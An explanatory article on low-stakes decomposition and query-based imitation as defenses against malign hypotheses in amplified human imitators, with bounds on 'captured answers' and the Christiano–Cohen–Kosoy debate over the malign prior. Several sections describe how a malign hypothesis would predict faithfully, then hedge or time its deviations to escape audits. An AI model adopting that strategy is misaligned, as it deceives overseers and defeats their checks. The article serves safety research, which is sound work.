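# Low-stakes decomposition as a defense against malign hypotheses in amplified human imitation

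## Human imitators, amplification and captured answers

Low-stakes decomposition is a proposed defense against one way that AI systems that learn to imitate people could fail. An imitator predicts what a particular human would answer to a question and gives that prediction as its own answer. Some imitators weigh many candidate models of the human against each other. One of those models may predict the human accurately for years and then, on a question where a wrong answer would do great damage, predict something the human would never say. Under certain conditions, an imitator that keeps comparing its answers with the real human's can give only a limited number of such wrong answers. The defense splits a large task into small steps so that these errors cannot add up to a catastrophe.

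### A Bayesian imitator

For example, a learner might have three models of an engineer who answers yes-or-no questions about a town's water supply. The true model gets her probabilities right. A crude model leans towards "yes" on everything. A malign model matches the true one on all but a few questions. Before the engineer answers anything, the learner gives each model a prior weight. Someone then asks her whether a valve is safe to leave in place, and she answers "no". The learner multiplies each model's weight by the probability that model gave to "no", then rescales the weights to sum to one.

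| Model | Prior weight | Probability given to "no" | Product | Updated weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0.20 | 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.375 |
| Crude | 0.70 | 0.3 | 0.21 | 0.4375 |
| Malign | 0.10 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.1875 |

The crude model still leads, but after ten answers of this sort its weight is below one in ten thousand, while the true model holds about two thirds of the total and the malign model about one third. Accurate prediction alone has more than tripled the malign model's share. But the ratio of its weight to the true model's is still one to two, as it was at the start (0.10 to 0.20). This is the prior ratio, R = ε/δ, where ε is the total prior weight of all malign hypotheses and δ is the prior weight of the true model. No amount of evidence on which the two models agree can change it.

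Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, study a learner that updates in this way, with any countable list of models in place of the three. The weight of a model π after a history h is

w(π | h) ∝ w(π) · ∏ π(aₖ | hₖ)

where w(π) is the prior weight, aₖ is the answer at step k and hₖ is everything that came before it. The product runs only over the steps at which the human, and not the imitator, chose the answer. So the imitator's own answers teach it nothing about the human, and a wrong answer that nobody checks leaves every weight where it was. An audit, which means asking the real human the question that the imitator answered and updating on the reply, turns a deviation into evidence.

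Cohen and colleagues make only one assumption about the human, called realizability, which is that the true model is on the list with a prior weight above zero. The assumption is weak in that the list may include every program that computes a way of answering questions, but strong in that one of those programs must match the human's probabilities exactly. *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, the post that announced the paper, adds that an imitator can be bigger than the person it models, which removes the usual worry about a learner having to contain a world that contains the learner. Without realizability, δ is zero and R is undefined.

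### Amplification and HCH

A perfect imitation of an engineer can answer only the questions that engineer can answer. Amplification is a way to answer harder questions by splitting them into many easier ones and giving each to a copy of the human or the imitator.

Suppose the town wants to know whether to repair its water-treatment plant or replace it. The copy at the top asks one copy what repair would cost over thirty years, another what replacement would cost, and a third how safe the water would be in the meantime. Each of those three asks two more copies. The third, for instance, asks one which contaminants the old plant lets through and the other how often its pumps fail. There are ten questions in all, and each copy sees only its own question and the replies it gets back.

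If every copy may consult further copies without end, the result is an idealized tree that the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano named HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH". Nobody could run HCH with real people, and even a finite tree can be far too big. If each copy asks ten questions and the tree goes six levels below the top, it contains 1,111,111 calls. At five minutes each, they would take about 93,000 hours, or some 46 years of full-time work for one person.

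*Just Imitate Humans?*, an online post on the safety of human imitators, gives two reasons for using them in place of humans. Imitators could run much faster than a person thinks, and in very many copies.

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) turned the idea into a training method. A person answers a question with a model's help by choosing subquestions, reading the model's replies and composing an answer. The model then learns to predict what the person and model together would have said, and the cycle repeats with the improved model. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) calls this loop imitative amplification. To reduce the person's work, Christiano and colleagues also trained a "human predictor" to take over choosing subquestions and composing answers. Their experiments used five toy problems, with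 a hand-coded program in the person's role. Learning how to split the questions needed tens of thousands of examples, while learning the same problems directly from correct answers needed tens of millions.

The substitution changes the pattern of errors, though, because ten engineers in ten rooms would make mistakes more or less independently, while ten calls to one imitator all use the same weights. A malign model with influence over one call has influence over all ten, so a false answer about contaminants may be accompanied by a false answer about pumps that is consistent with it.

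### Why a simplicity prior might contain malign hypotheses

A malign hypothesis is a model of the human that predicts accurately until a wrong answer would serve some aim of its own. A captured answer is an answer from the imitator that such a hypothesis determines and that the true human would not have given. Nobody would put a malign hypothesis on a learner's list of hypotheses on purpose, so it is not obvious why the list should contain one.

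Christiano argued in *What does the universal prior actually look like?* (2016) that a preference for simple explanations could be enough to introduce a malign hypothesis. Mark Xu gave the argument its best-known form in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020). The Solomonoff prior treats every computer program as a hypothesis and halves a program's weight for each additional bit of length. In its pure form, it ignores how long programs take to run. Cohen and colleagues offer much the same rule as an example of a prior for their imitator.

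The shortest program that predicts what a person types next might simulate the person and the room around them. It might instead simulate the whole universe from the beginning and then locate the person, which takes far more computation but perhaps fewer bits, because the early universe is easier to describe than a room. Or it might simulate another universe whose inhabitants have a reason to simulate ours. Xu estimates that 10 to 1,000 bytes could specify a universe in which beings with preferences arise. His reference point is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a few fixed rules. He estimates that the rules, a starting pattern and a rule for reading off the output take about 16 bytes in total.

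Beings in such a universe could work out that some learner elsewhere gives weight to the program that contains them, and that they can sway its predictions by controlling their universe's output. They can concentrate their predictive effort where a captured answer would be worth having. They can ignore every world except those that use a version of the prior favorable to them, a share Xu guesses to be between one in a million and one in a billion, and within those worlds they can focus on the perhaps one decision in a thousand that matters.

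The figures are guesses, and the main doubt about the argument is whether describing the data by way of another universe can be shorter than describing them directly. Cohen and Hutter raise this objection in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*. If the beings broadcast data drawn at random from important and exploitable worlds, then a program could draw from the same collection of worlds without containing any beings, and that program ought to be shorter. Christiano had also noted that a direct model needs many bits to specify where in the universe its data come from, which seemed to leave room for a rival. Cohen and Hutter answer that the beings must pick out the same location, which takes just as many bits. Defenders of the argument reply that a direct program must spell out what makes a decision important, whereas intelligent beings can work that out for themselves without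 making the program longer. No one has settled the matter by calculation. Cohen and Hutter report that Christiano himself regards his argument as only possibly correct for the advanced systems that people will end up building.

The dispute matters to the defense because it affects R. If the prior halves a program's weight for each added bit, a malign program twenty bits shorter than the true model has about a million times its weight, and one twenty bits longer has about a millionth. A disagreement of a few dozen bits about the lengths of programs that nobody can write down is therefore a disagreement about whether R is negligible or enormous.

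In a review of Xu's post, Vanessa Kosoy argues that the same problem threatens any sufficiently powerful learner that prefers simple explanations, frames its hypotheses directly in terms of its own inputs and outputs, and can reason about which civilizations might want to simulate it. The problem therefore can't be dismissed just because no computer can calculate the Solomonoff prior. Opinion remains divided. Cole Wyeth, previously a skeptic, gives the argument some credence in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025), but has many reservations about whether it works.

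### Accurate prediction first, deviation later

One objection is that a simplicity prior should favor a program that always predicts the human correctly over one that does so a thousand times and then switches, because the switch should make the program longer. Xu replies that the program's text need not contain the switch. The program specifies a universe, and the beings who arise there decide for their own reasons to predict well first and use their influence afterwards. This reply works only for hypotheses that contain something able to plan. A malign hypothesis without planners would need extra code to specify when to switch, which would lower its prior probability.

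The engineer example shows why a malign model might wait before deviating. After ten answers it holds a third of the weight. Suppose it now gives 99 percent to "yes" on a question where the true model gives 90 percent to "no". If the imitator draws its answer at random from the weighted predictions, the chance of a "yes" rises from 10 percent to about 40. But if someone then asks the engineer and she says "no", the malign model's weight drops from a third to about half a percent, so a single deviation removes nearly all its influence. Beings who understood this would not deviate on a question about a valve. They would predict faithfully on every question that didn't matter to them and deviate where a wrong answer gained them most, or where they expected no audit.

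Another reviewer of Xu's post draws a more optimistic conclusion from the same arithmetic. Given enough data, Solomonoff induction predicts as well as the best program in any computable world, so malign agents cannot use their influence for long without losing it. The reviewer notes a large exception, which is that the guarantee fails when the world's behavior depends on the learner's own predictions. This exception applies to an imitator whose answers people act on. The guarantee also covers only the long run, so it does not prevent a single early answer from doing irreparable harm.

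### The defense as three claims

The defense does not require that captured answers never occur. It requires that they be few and that they do little damage, alone or together. That comes to three claims, any of which could fail while the others hold:

1. Captured answers are limited in number. Given realizability and enough audits, deviations cost malign hypotheses their weight, so the prior ratio R helps to set a ceiling, the capture budget.
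2. Each step can be made nearly harmless. A step is one call to the imitator, and its stake is the most harm that a wrong answer there can do if all the other answers are correct.
3. A limited number of captures cannot combine into a catastrophe, even if one malign hypothesis picks the steps and coordinates the wrong answers.

A low-stakes decomposition is a division of a task that satisfies the last claim for a given capture budget. Not every division does. In the water-plant tree, a false report on pump failures might shift the recommendation slightly, but the answer from the copy at the top is the recommendation, so capturing that copy is enough to replace it. If acting on the wrong recommendation would be catastrophic, the tree is not a low-stakes decomposition even for a capture budget of one.

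No single text appears to make all three claims. The limit on captured answers comes from work on Bayesian imitation, and the idea of harmless individual steps comes from Christiano's writing on low-stakes alignment. The problem of combined errors is most closely related to the theory of computing with faulty parts. The combined argument is a reconstruction, and support for each claim in its own setting does not show that one system could satisfy all of them.

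The closest discussion is in the comments on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*. One commenter assumes that the true model has prior weight at least δ and the malign hypotheses have at most ε, and derives a number of queries to the human that grows with ε/δ. Another considers HCH and suggests that the imitator's chance of catastrophe might then be allowed to be at most about 1 + 1/N times the human's, where N is the scale of the tree. This would require a more faithful imitator as the tree grows, whereas low-stakes decomposition would reduce the damage that an unfaithful answer can do.

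## How many answers a malign hypothesis can capture

The first of the three claims, that captured answers are limited in number, has a short proof in the simplest setting. The human is deterministic, which means that the question and everything that came before it fix her answer completely. She also reveals her true answer after every step, whether or not the imitator got it right. (The limit does not cover deviations that nobody reveals.)

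### A human with fixed answers

Suppose the imitator draws one hypothesis at random, in proportion to the current weights, and gives that hypothesis's answer. Let pₜ be the probability that this procedure produces the engineer's true answer at step t. The chance of a wrong answer is then 1 − pₜ, and over n steps

expected wrong answers = Σ (1 − pₜ) ≤ Σ −ln pₜ = −ln(p₁ · p₂ · … · pₙ) ≤ ln(1/δ)

The first inequality holds because 1 − p is never larger than −ln p. At p = 0.9 the two are 0.1 and 0.105, and at p = 0.5 they are 0.5 and 0.69. The equality holds because logarithms turn products into sums. The product p₁ · p₂ · … · pₙ is the probability that the mixture of hypotheses assigned, before any evidence came in, to the engineer's actual sequence of answers. The true model assigns that sequence probability one and has prior weight δ, so the mixture assigns it probability at least δ.

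*Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* (Chernov, Hutter and Schmidhuber, 2007) gives this derivation for the Solomonoff prior, where ln(1/δ) is about 0.69 times the length in bits of the shortest program for the true model. The derivation doesn't depend on which questions come up or in what order, so the limit holds even if an adversary picks them.

If every hypothesis that isn't malign agrees with the engineer, only the malign weight ε and the true model's weight δ matter. After rescaling, the true model's share is δ/(δ + ε), or 1/(1 + R), and the limit becomes ln(1 + R). If malign hypotheses start with 2^100 (about 10^30) times the weight of the true model, the expected number of captured answers is at most about 69.

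That figure is an average over the imitator's random draws, and an unlucky run could contain more. By the Chernoff bound, the chance of 110 or more is below one in ten thousand. Someone designing a decomposition could therefore use 110 as the capture budget, which a run would very rarely exceed.

### Ordinary ignorance and captured answers

The assumption that all the other hypotheses agree with the engineer is unrealistic. Most of a learner's initial hypotheses will be crude, and the true model's prior weight will be tiny. In the comments on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Christiano guesses that this weight is below 2^(-10^14), the weight of a program a hundred trillion bits long. With that δ, the ln(1/δ) limit allows about 70 trillion wrong answers, which is too many for the limit to be useful.

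Nearly all of those would be ordinary mistakes by hypotheses that do not yet know the engineer well. Chernov and colleagues do not separate such mistakes from captured answers, but a small change to their derivation does. Let m be the weight of the malign hypotheses that still fit the evidence, measured on the scale of the prior, without rescaling. Let x be the part of m that backs a wrong answer at the current step. The total weight of all surviving hypotheses is at least m + δ, so the chance that the imitator draws a malign hypothesis and gets a wrong answer from it is at most x/(m + δ). When the engineer reveals her answer, m falls to m − x. The same inequality as before gives

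x/(m + δ) ≤ ln(m + δ) − ln(m − x + δ)

When we add these differences over all steps, all but the first and last terms cancel, and the total is at most ln(ε + δ) − ln δ, which is again ln(1 + R). Crude hypotheses can add mistakes of their own, but they cannot raise the limit on captured answers for this imitator.

The ordinary mistakes should also run out much sooner than the figure of 70 trillion suggests. Chernov and colleagues give the example of a learner that repeatedly sees the same random picture, 512 pixels square with 16.7 million possible colors per pixel. Describing the picture takes about 6.3 million bits, so the basic limit allows millions of errors. But one look at the picture supplies all of those bits, and their sharper limit on future errors then shrinks to a small constant. The imitation paper's lead author, Michael Cohen, makes a similar point about written text in the thread.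 If a learner's first observation is a whole paragraph, he would expect at least half of the hypotheses that outweigh the true one to have predicted a different paragraph and to be eliminated at once. Malign hypotheses survive because they predict the paragraphs correctly. Cohen reckons that after these easy eliminations, the true model's weight is roughly the inverse of R and does not depend on the hundred trillion bits.

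### Majority votes and single-hypothesis learners

The limit depends on how the imitator turns its weights into an answer. *Bounds on the Sample Complexity of Bayesian Learning* (Haussler, Kearns and Schapire, 1994) compares three rules: drawing a hypothesis at random, taking a weighted majority vote, which gives the answer with the most weight behind it, and following only the single most probable hypothesis. If the truth is a random draw from the learner's prior, the vote has the lowest possible chance of error at each step, and drawing at random is nearly as good. Following the single most probable hypothesis can do quite badly.

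When the vote gives a wrong answer, the true answer had at most half of the surviving weight. The hypotheses that predicted anything else are eliminated once the engineer answers, so each wrong vote at least halves the total. If only malign hypotheses disagree with her, the total starts at δ + ε and never falls below δ, so it can halve at most log₂(1 + R) times. When R is 2^100, that allows at most 100 captured answers. This bound is deterministic. When R is below one, the malign hypotheses never have a majority, so the vote never produces a captured answer, whereas random draws always leave them some small chance.

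However, the vote is more vulnerable to crude hypotheses. If they split it almost evenly, a small amount of malign weight can decide the outcome, and captures are no longer cleanly separate from ordinary mistakes. The imitator could ask the human whenever the vote is close, but this would take more of the human's time.

The single-hypothesis learner's expected errors can grow in proportion to the number of hypotheses, rather than its logarithm. In *Convergence of Discrete MDL for Sequential Prediction*, Poland and Hutter construct a case with N hypotheses of equal weight. The truth is an endless run of ones. Each of the N − 1 rivals switches from predicting ones to predicting zeros at a different step, so each step eliminates exactly one rival. Their learner scores each possible next symbol by the best single hypothesis that allows it. The two symbols tie at every step until the last rival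 is gone, so the learner predicts fifty-fifty until then. With a thousand hypotheses, it makes about 500 errors in expectation. A learner drawing from the full mixture would make between six and seven, because only one of the surviving hypotheses is wrong at each step.

Each rival in this example is, in effect, a malign hypothesis with its own time to deviate. If every rival starts with slightly more weight than the true model, a learner that always follows the highest-weighted hypothesis errs each time that hypothesis deviates, then moves on to the next rival. There can be at most R such rivals, since each needs a weight of at least δ and their total weight is ε. So the learner can err about R times. For R = 2^100, an imitator giving a billion captured answers a second would take some 40 trillion years to make that many errors.

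The general theorem has the same form. Poland and Hutter bound the mixture's total squared error by ln(1/δ) and the single-hypothesis learner's by 1/δ + ln(1/δ). The example shows that the second bound is tight up to a constant factor. Their later paper, *Asymptotics of Discrete MDL for Online Prediction* (2005), shows that the gap remains even when every hypothesis is a coin with a fixed bias, so the gap can arise without a malign hypothesis.

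Even a limit of R assumes that the learner finds the best hypothesis. *Prediction Under Imperfect Compression* (2026) considers a learner that accepts any hypothesis for which the combined description length of hypothesis and data is within a fixed percentage of the shortest. As data accumulate, that percentage permits more extra length, and eventually the learner can accept a hypothesis that is fitted to the data seen so far but predicts the next item badly. In the paper's construction, the expected squared error at each step never falls below a quarter, so the total error has no limit.

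These results matter because learners of this type are common. Poland and Hutter observe that fitting one neural network with a penalty for complexity, and then predicting from that network alone, is roughly what their single-hypothesis learner does. How well this describes gradient descent is a separate question.

### What a captured answer costs in bits

A malign hypothesis can avoid losing all its weight over one deviation by giving probability q to the wrong answer and 1 − q to the true one. When the engineer reveals the true answer, the hypothesis keeps a fraction 1 − q of its weight, a loss of −log₂(1 − q) bits. As long as it still far outweighs the true model, the imitator gives the wrong answer with probability about q.

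The base-2 logarithm of R gives a malign hypothesis's initial lead over the true model in bits. If R = 2^100, the malign hypothesis starts 100 bits ahead, and it has little influence once it loses that lead. The table shows how many answers it can capture with a 100-bit lead at different degrees of hedging.

| Probability on the wrong answer | Bits lost per deviation | Deviations until the lead is gone | Expected captured answers |
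|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0145 | 6,897 | 69 |
| 0.1 | 0.152 | 658 | 66 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 100 | 50 |
| 0.9 | 3.32 | 30 | 27 |
| 0.99 | 6.64 | 15 | 15 |
| 1 | all of them | 1 | 1 |

A malign hypothesis can reach the limit of 69 captured answers only by hedging very heavily, which scatters those answers at random among thousands of questions. An attack that needs particular answers to be wrong can capture at most 15 at 99 percent reliability, and just one if the hypothesis commits fully.

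The expected number of captured answers cannot exceed ln(1 + R) even when many malign hypotheses coordinate perfectly. If half of the malign weight deviates on a question and the other half predicts faithfully, the effect on the mixture is exactly that of one hypothesis with q = 0.5. Poor coordination can bring the expected number well below this bound. For example, if all the malign hypotheses deviate on the same question, they capture only one answer between them, and the engineer's reply eliminates them all.

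Cohen thinks a good deal of such crowding is likely because some moments are much better than others for a harmful answer. Spreading deviations out would help malign hypotheses as a group, but not the one that settles for a worse moment. Christiano answers that a competent planner would avoid a crowded moment if the learner is likely to notice the disagreement and ask the human. The amount of crowding affects how close the mixture comes to its limit of 69. It matters much more for a single-hypothesis learner, where it determines whether there are a handful of errors or something like R.

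Longer answers can reveal more about the human, but they don't lower the limit in the worst case. Chernov and colleagues point out that a yes-or-no answer can give the learner at most one bit of information. An answer chosen from a thousand options could give it about ten bits, which suggests a limit ten times smaller. But if the hypotheses only ever disagree between two of those options, the limit is the same as for yes-or-no answers. For example, a malign hypothesis might write a whole page exactly as the engineer would, apart from one "not".

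### A human whose answers vary

Real people are not deterministic. The engineer might say "yes" half the time when asked on different days whether a half-worn pump should be replaced. A single answer can then no longer prove a hypothesis wrong, and it is unclear which answers count as captured. A natural measure of deviation at a step is the total variation distance, dₜ. For a yes-or-no question, this is the absolute difference between the imitator's probability of "yes" and the human's. It is also the probability that the two give different answers when their random choices are matched as closely as possible. So the sum of dₜ over many steps is roughly the number of answers that the imitator's errors have changed.

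The results that Chernov and colleagues collect imply that the expected sum of dₜ², over any number of steps, is at most ln(1/δ)/2. The squares make all the difference. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a limit on the sum of squares gives a weaker limit on the plain sum:

expected total deviation over n steps ≤ √(n · ln(1/δ)/2)

If ln(1/δ) is 69, which again assumes that only the malign hypotheses and the true model are under consideration, the limit is about 590 changed answers in ten thousand steps, 5,900 in a million, and 59,000 in a hundred million. The limit keeps growing with the number of steps, but it becomes a smaller share of all answers.

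A malign hypothesis can come close to this limit. On questions where the engineer is evenly divided, it could give "yes" a probability of 50.59 percent instead of 50. Each such shift lowers the natural logarithm of its weight relative to the true model's by about 0.00007 on average. After a million questions, the hypothesis has lost 69, which is the whole lead, and changed about 5,900 answers. A reply in the thread on *Formal Solution* warns of this difficulty in moving from deterministic to varying humans, because a series of probabilities can shrink to zero and still have an infinite sum.

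The number of large shifts is limited however long the imitator runs because, as Poland and Hutter note, a finite total of squared errors caps how many times the error can exceed any given size. With ln(1/δ) at 69, a yes-or-no imitator can be off by more than 10 percentage points about 3,500 times in expectation, and by more than 50 points about 140 times.

For the defense, the more useful question is how often the imitator gives an answer that the human would hardly ever give, such as "leave it in place" about a valve that is plainly failing. Chernov and colleagues' inequality also covers another measure, the Hellinger distance, which compares the square roots of probabilities, and from it a short calculation gives a much better limit for such answers. Call some answers disastrous, and let H be the number of disastrous answers the human herself would be expected to give to the same questions.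 The imitator's expected number is then at most

(√H + √ln(1/δ))²

If she would never give such an answer, the limit is 69, as in the deterministic case. With a million questions, the limit is 87 if she would give such an answer once in a million questions, and about 336 if she would give one once in ten thousand, though 100 of those would have been hers anyway. The square-root growth in n therefore matters mainly for answers she gives fairly often. Shifts in those answers can still do harm if thousands of judgment calls are all shifted in the same direction.

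*Strong Asymptotic Assertions for Discrete MDL in Regression and Classification* makes explicit that the Hellinger limit holds for any inputs, so the imitator's questions need not resemble each other or follow any pattern. However, the results for a human whose answers vary are weaker than the deterministic ones. The calculation that separated captured answers from ordinary mistakes relied on weights that only fall, but when answers vary, chance can raise a malign hypothesis's weight relative to the true model's. There is also no equally simple way to set the crude hypotheses aside.

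The limits are also averages over the human's answers, and a designer would want limits that hold with high probability. *Concentration and Confidence for Discrete Bayesian Sequence Predictors* (2013) gives such a version. For 99 percent confidence, it raises the 69 in the square-root formula to about 1,300, and the limit for a million steps from 5,900 changed answers to about 25,500. Some increase is unavoidable. The same paper constructs a case with only two hypotheses in which, on these figures, the total has at least a one percent chance of exceeding 230.

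### The dispute over R

How much R matters depends on the type of learner. The table gives the limits for a deterministic human who reveals every answer, when all non-malign hypotheses agree with her.

| Prior ratio R | Random draw from the mixture (expected) | Majority vote (at most) | Single most probable hypothesis (at most, roughly) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2^−20 | 0.000001 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.7 | 1 | 1 |
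| 2^20 | 14 | 20 | 1 million |
| 2^100 | 69 | 100 | 10^30 |
| 2^1000 | 693 | 1,000 | 10^301 |

The main debate about the size of R is between Christiano, Cohen and Kosoy in the comments on *Formal Solution*. Christiano gives significant probability to R being 2^100 or more, and believes that the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky does too. If models of a human are a trillion bits long, a hundred-bit difference is one part in ten billion. Christiano would be surprised if the shortest intended model and the shortest malign one were that close in length, unless they shared nearly everything except a small, separable part that contains their aims. Nothing guarantees that the intended model is the shorter one, either.

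Cohen's best guess is that R is below one, for a reason close to the objection that a switch makes a program longer. The part of a malign hypothesis that works out the human's answer is itself a hypothesis, and should be shorter than the whole. On this view, malign hypotheses are hardly worth worrying about.

Christiano replies that a part of a program can be longer than the program, because a short program can generate a long one and then run it. If the true model is a detailed, direct simulation of a human, then a program that reasons its way to that simulation will be shorter, even though it runs the simulation as a subroutine. Cohen responds that whatever reasoning compresses the human so well could itself serve as an honest hypothesis, with the malign aims left out. Christiano considers that step the central problem. If it worked, he says, one could use the simplest model with no further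 defense.

In another exchange, Christiano explains where the malign advantage might come from. The simplicity prior is poor, and intelligent beings inside a hypothesis can swap it for a better one and infer the human faster than the learner does. Cohen had asked whether such an argument proves too much, since a second malign hypothesis might then beat the first in the same way, and a third might beat the second. Christiano sees no reason for that to happen, because the bad prior has already been replaced.

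Cohen and Christiano also disagree about how R divides up. Cohen points out that one malign hypothesis with a huge weight is much less of a threat than many small ones, since a single answer from the human can remove it. Christiano answers that if a malign program is 100 bits shorter than the intended one, adding spare bits to it yields around 2^100 variants that are all still shorter. The spare bits might be junk, or they might do something useful, such as setting a different time to deviate. This changes little for the mixture, since the limit already allows for any division of the malign weight, but the single-hypothesis learner could make 10^30 errors instead of one.

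Christiano still thinks Cohen's view is clearly wrong in the limit of very large computations, where simple universes would fill up with planners. He thinks it is probably wrong for smaller models too, but says someone should examine that case more seriously. Cohen remains unconvinced that the planners come without meaningful extra length.

Kosoy's initial view was closer to Cohen's. She argued that R could be large only if the laws of physics were unusually easy to compress as part of a malign simulation, in which case we would almost certainly be living in one and would have worse problems than AI. She later withdrew this argument, conceding that a malign hypothesis can explain why the learner is at the kind of point that is worth attacking. This saves many bits on the "bridge rules", the part of a hypothesis that specifies where in its universe the learner's data come from.

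Her remedy is a different prior, built to cancel that saving. It works in four stages:

1. Draw a hypothesis from the Solomonoff prior.
2. Draw a number n from a simple distribution that makes very large values fairly common.
3. Build a finite automaton, a simple machine that moves between a fixed set of states as it reads its input, with n states and random rules for moving between them.
4. Run the hypothesis's output through the automaton, and use the result as the prediction.

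Kosoy thinks of the hypothesis as choosing the physics, which should have a short description but may take a lot of computation. The automaton chooses the bridge rules, which may take many bits to describe but should need little computation. Because every hypothesis gets a large automaton, a hypothesis gains no advantage from needing only short bridge rules. She acknowledges that the new prior differs from the old one only by a constant factor, but the advantage she is trying to remove is also only a constant factor.

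Christiano had once tried something similar, but his version had a problem with giant universes that run every possible computation, with the bridge rules picking out the right one. Kosoy replies that her scheme penalizes this very heavily. Picking out an n-bit program requires a specific automaton with at least on the order of n states, and a random automaton contains it with probability far below 2^−n, the weight the program would have had in the first place.

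Christiano's broader objection is harder to answer. Bridge rules are only one way a universal prior is predictably wrong. Others include the choice of programming language and how a learner should reason about which observer it is. He fears that an attacker could exploit any flaw left in the prior. Kosoy expects most flaws to be harmless, because a biased prior favors universes that share its bias, and attackers who evolved in such universes would tend to target worlds like their own. The bias would then raise or lower ε and δ together. Christiano doubts that the match would be close enough.

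He would rather make the learner at least as good at reasoning as any attacker inside one of its hypotheses. If the attacker notices that some decisions matter more than others, the learner should notice too and adjust its beliefs. Nobody in the exchange claims to know how to build such a learner. Kosoy's prior can at least be written down, and it would not need to be perfect for an imitator that uses the whole mixture. A prior that cut R from 2^1000 to 2^100 would still leave an attacker far ahead of the true model, but it would lower the upper bound on the expected number of captured answers from 693 to 69.

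## What it costs to prevent every captured answer

Limiting captured answers to 69 isn't enough if any one of them could cause a catastrophe. To prevent them all, the imitator can ask the engineer a question instead of answering it whenever plausible hypotheses disagree about what she would say. Unlike an audit, this query happens before the imitator answers, so it prevents the wrong answer from being given.

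jessicat (2016), in *Reliable prediction*, suggested this approach for predicting a human's answers to yes-or-no questions. The idea comes from a framework in learning theory called KWIK, for "knows what it knows". Suppose the learner consults a hundred experts, at least one of them good. If all the experts who have done well so far give nearly the same probability, the learner adopts it. If they differ, the learner says "I don't know", sees the human's answer and penalizes the experts who predicted badly. The drawback, which jessicat points out, is that guarantees are hard to prove for anything richer than a small set of experts or a class of linear predictors.

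### An imitator that asks when its models disagree

Cohen and colleagues extend the idea to any countable list of models and to humans whose answers vary. At each step, their imitator does the following:

1. It ranks the models by current weight. It keeps a model if that model's weight is at least α times the combined weight of the model itself and everything ranked above it. The designer chooses α, a small positive number, and the models that pass form the top set.
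2. For each possible answer, it finds the lowest probability that any model in the top set assigns. It gives that answer with exactly that probability.
3. These minimum probabilities usually add up to less than one. With the leftover probability, θ, it asks the human and uses her answer.

In symbols, with a for an answer and h for the history,

probability of giving a unaided = min π(a | h), over all π in the top set

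θ = 1 − Σ min π(a | h), summed over all answers a

After ten of the engineer's answers, the true model holds about two thirds of the weight and the malign model about one third. If α is 0.01, both are in the top set and the crude model has dropped out. On an ordinary question, both give "no" 90 percent and "yes" 10 percent, so the minimums add up to one and the imitator never asks the engineer. On the question where the malign model gives "yes" 99 percent, the minimums are 10 percent for "yes" and 1 percent for "no", so the imitator asks the engineer the other 89 percent of the time. The imitator's own chance of answering "yes" stays at 10 percent, whereas a random draw from the weighted mixture would be "yes" about 40 percent of the time.

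The overall chance of "yes" still rises to about 19 percent, because the engineer herself sometimes says "yes" when asked. But an answer she would never give keeps a probability of zero as long as the true model is in the top set, so if the human is deterministic, there are no captured answers.

The defense therefore works only if the true model stays in the top set. Suppose 2^100 models have equal weight and only one is true. If α is 2^−50, the top set can hold 2^50 of them, and the true model has about one chance in 10^15 of being included. If it is left out, the malign models could deviate together without triggering a query. To be sure of including the true model, the designer has to set α no higher than that model's share of the weight, which is roughly 1/R when the prior ratio R is large. Cohen and colleagues recommend setting α a few orders of magnitude below the true model's prior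 weight, but they offer no general way to estimate that weight.

### Three theorems

Let w be the prior weight of the true model, |A| the number of possible answers and θₜ the probability of a query at step t. Theorem 2 concerns the top set:

probability that the true model is in the top set at every step ≥ 1 − α/w

Theorem 1 limits the queries:

expected value of Σ θₜ³ ≤ s, where s = |A| · α⁻³ · (24/w + 12)

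The theorem guarantees that queries become rare, but it doesn't limit their total number, because it only bounds the sum of the cubed query probabilities. If the query probability at step t were 1/√t, the cubes would add up to about 2.6 over an infinite run, yet the imitator would ask about 2,000 times in the first million steps and would never stop asking.

Theorem 5 is about bad events. Let B be an event in the first t steps that would have probability p if the human gave every answer. When the imitator runs instead, the probability that B occurs while the true model stays in the top set is at most

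t²s / [ log(t²s/(27p)) − 3 log log(1 + t^(2/3) s^(1/3)/(3p^(1/3))) ]³

This goes to zero as p does, so the imitator won't cause an event that the human would never cause. But it falls very slowly, roughly as the inverse cube of the number of digits in 1/p. The theorem also assumes that the world responds to an answer the same way whether the human or the imitator gave it.

Because α must be below w, the limit in Theorem 1 grows at least as fast as the fourth power of 1/w. Cohen and colleagues call this a weakness and do not know whether a better rate is possible. To reduce it, they suggest asking the human a long run of questions at the start and using the resulting weights as the new prior. If half the models disagree with her on each question, the true model's weight roughly doubles each time. This questioning removes crude models but not malign ones that predict her answers faithfully.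 If w is still 2^−100 after the crude models are gone, Theorem 1's limit is more than 10^122 for a human who answers only yes or no.

### Half a million models of a travel agent

The algorithm did far better than that in a toy experiment. Cohen and colleagues imagined an agent who recommends restaurants to three clients. For each request she makes four yes-or-no choices, such as whether the restaurant should have a Michelin star. The probability of a "yes" for each choice is 1/3, 2/3 or 1, depending on the client. Twelve probabilities therefore describe her completely, which gives 3^12, or 531,441, possible models. A client quits if another set of probabilities explains the recommendations already received more than 100 times better than the client's own set does.

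The imitator ran for 2^15 (32,768) steps with α at 10^−14. Over 20 random seeds, it queried the agent 486.75 ± 52.63 times, and no client quit. On average, three eighths of the steps contain a client request, so the agent handled only about 4 percent of the requests herself.

The imitator did this while being extremely cautious. A thousand steps into one run, the leading model gave one combination of choices for the second client a probability of 0.222. The imitator used 0.111 because another model still in the top set gave that probability, even though that model had only about a four-millionth of the leading model's weight.

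The theorems guarantee much less for the same case. The agent has 17 possible actions, counting "no recommendation". If all the models start with equal weight, Theorem 1 limits the sum of cubed query probabilities to about 2 × 10^50, but over 32,768 steps that sum cannot exceed 32,768 anyway. The theorem would start to limit the number of queries only after about 2 × 10^50 steps. Theorem 5's limit falls below one only if the event is so unlikely under the agent that the odds against it have more than ten billion billion digits. Only Theorem 2 is useful at these settings, because it limits the chance that the true model ever drops out of the top set to about five in a billion.

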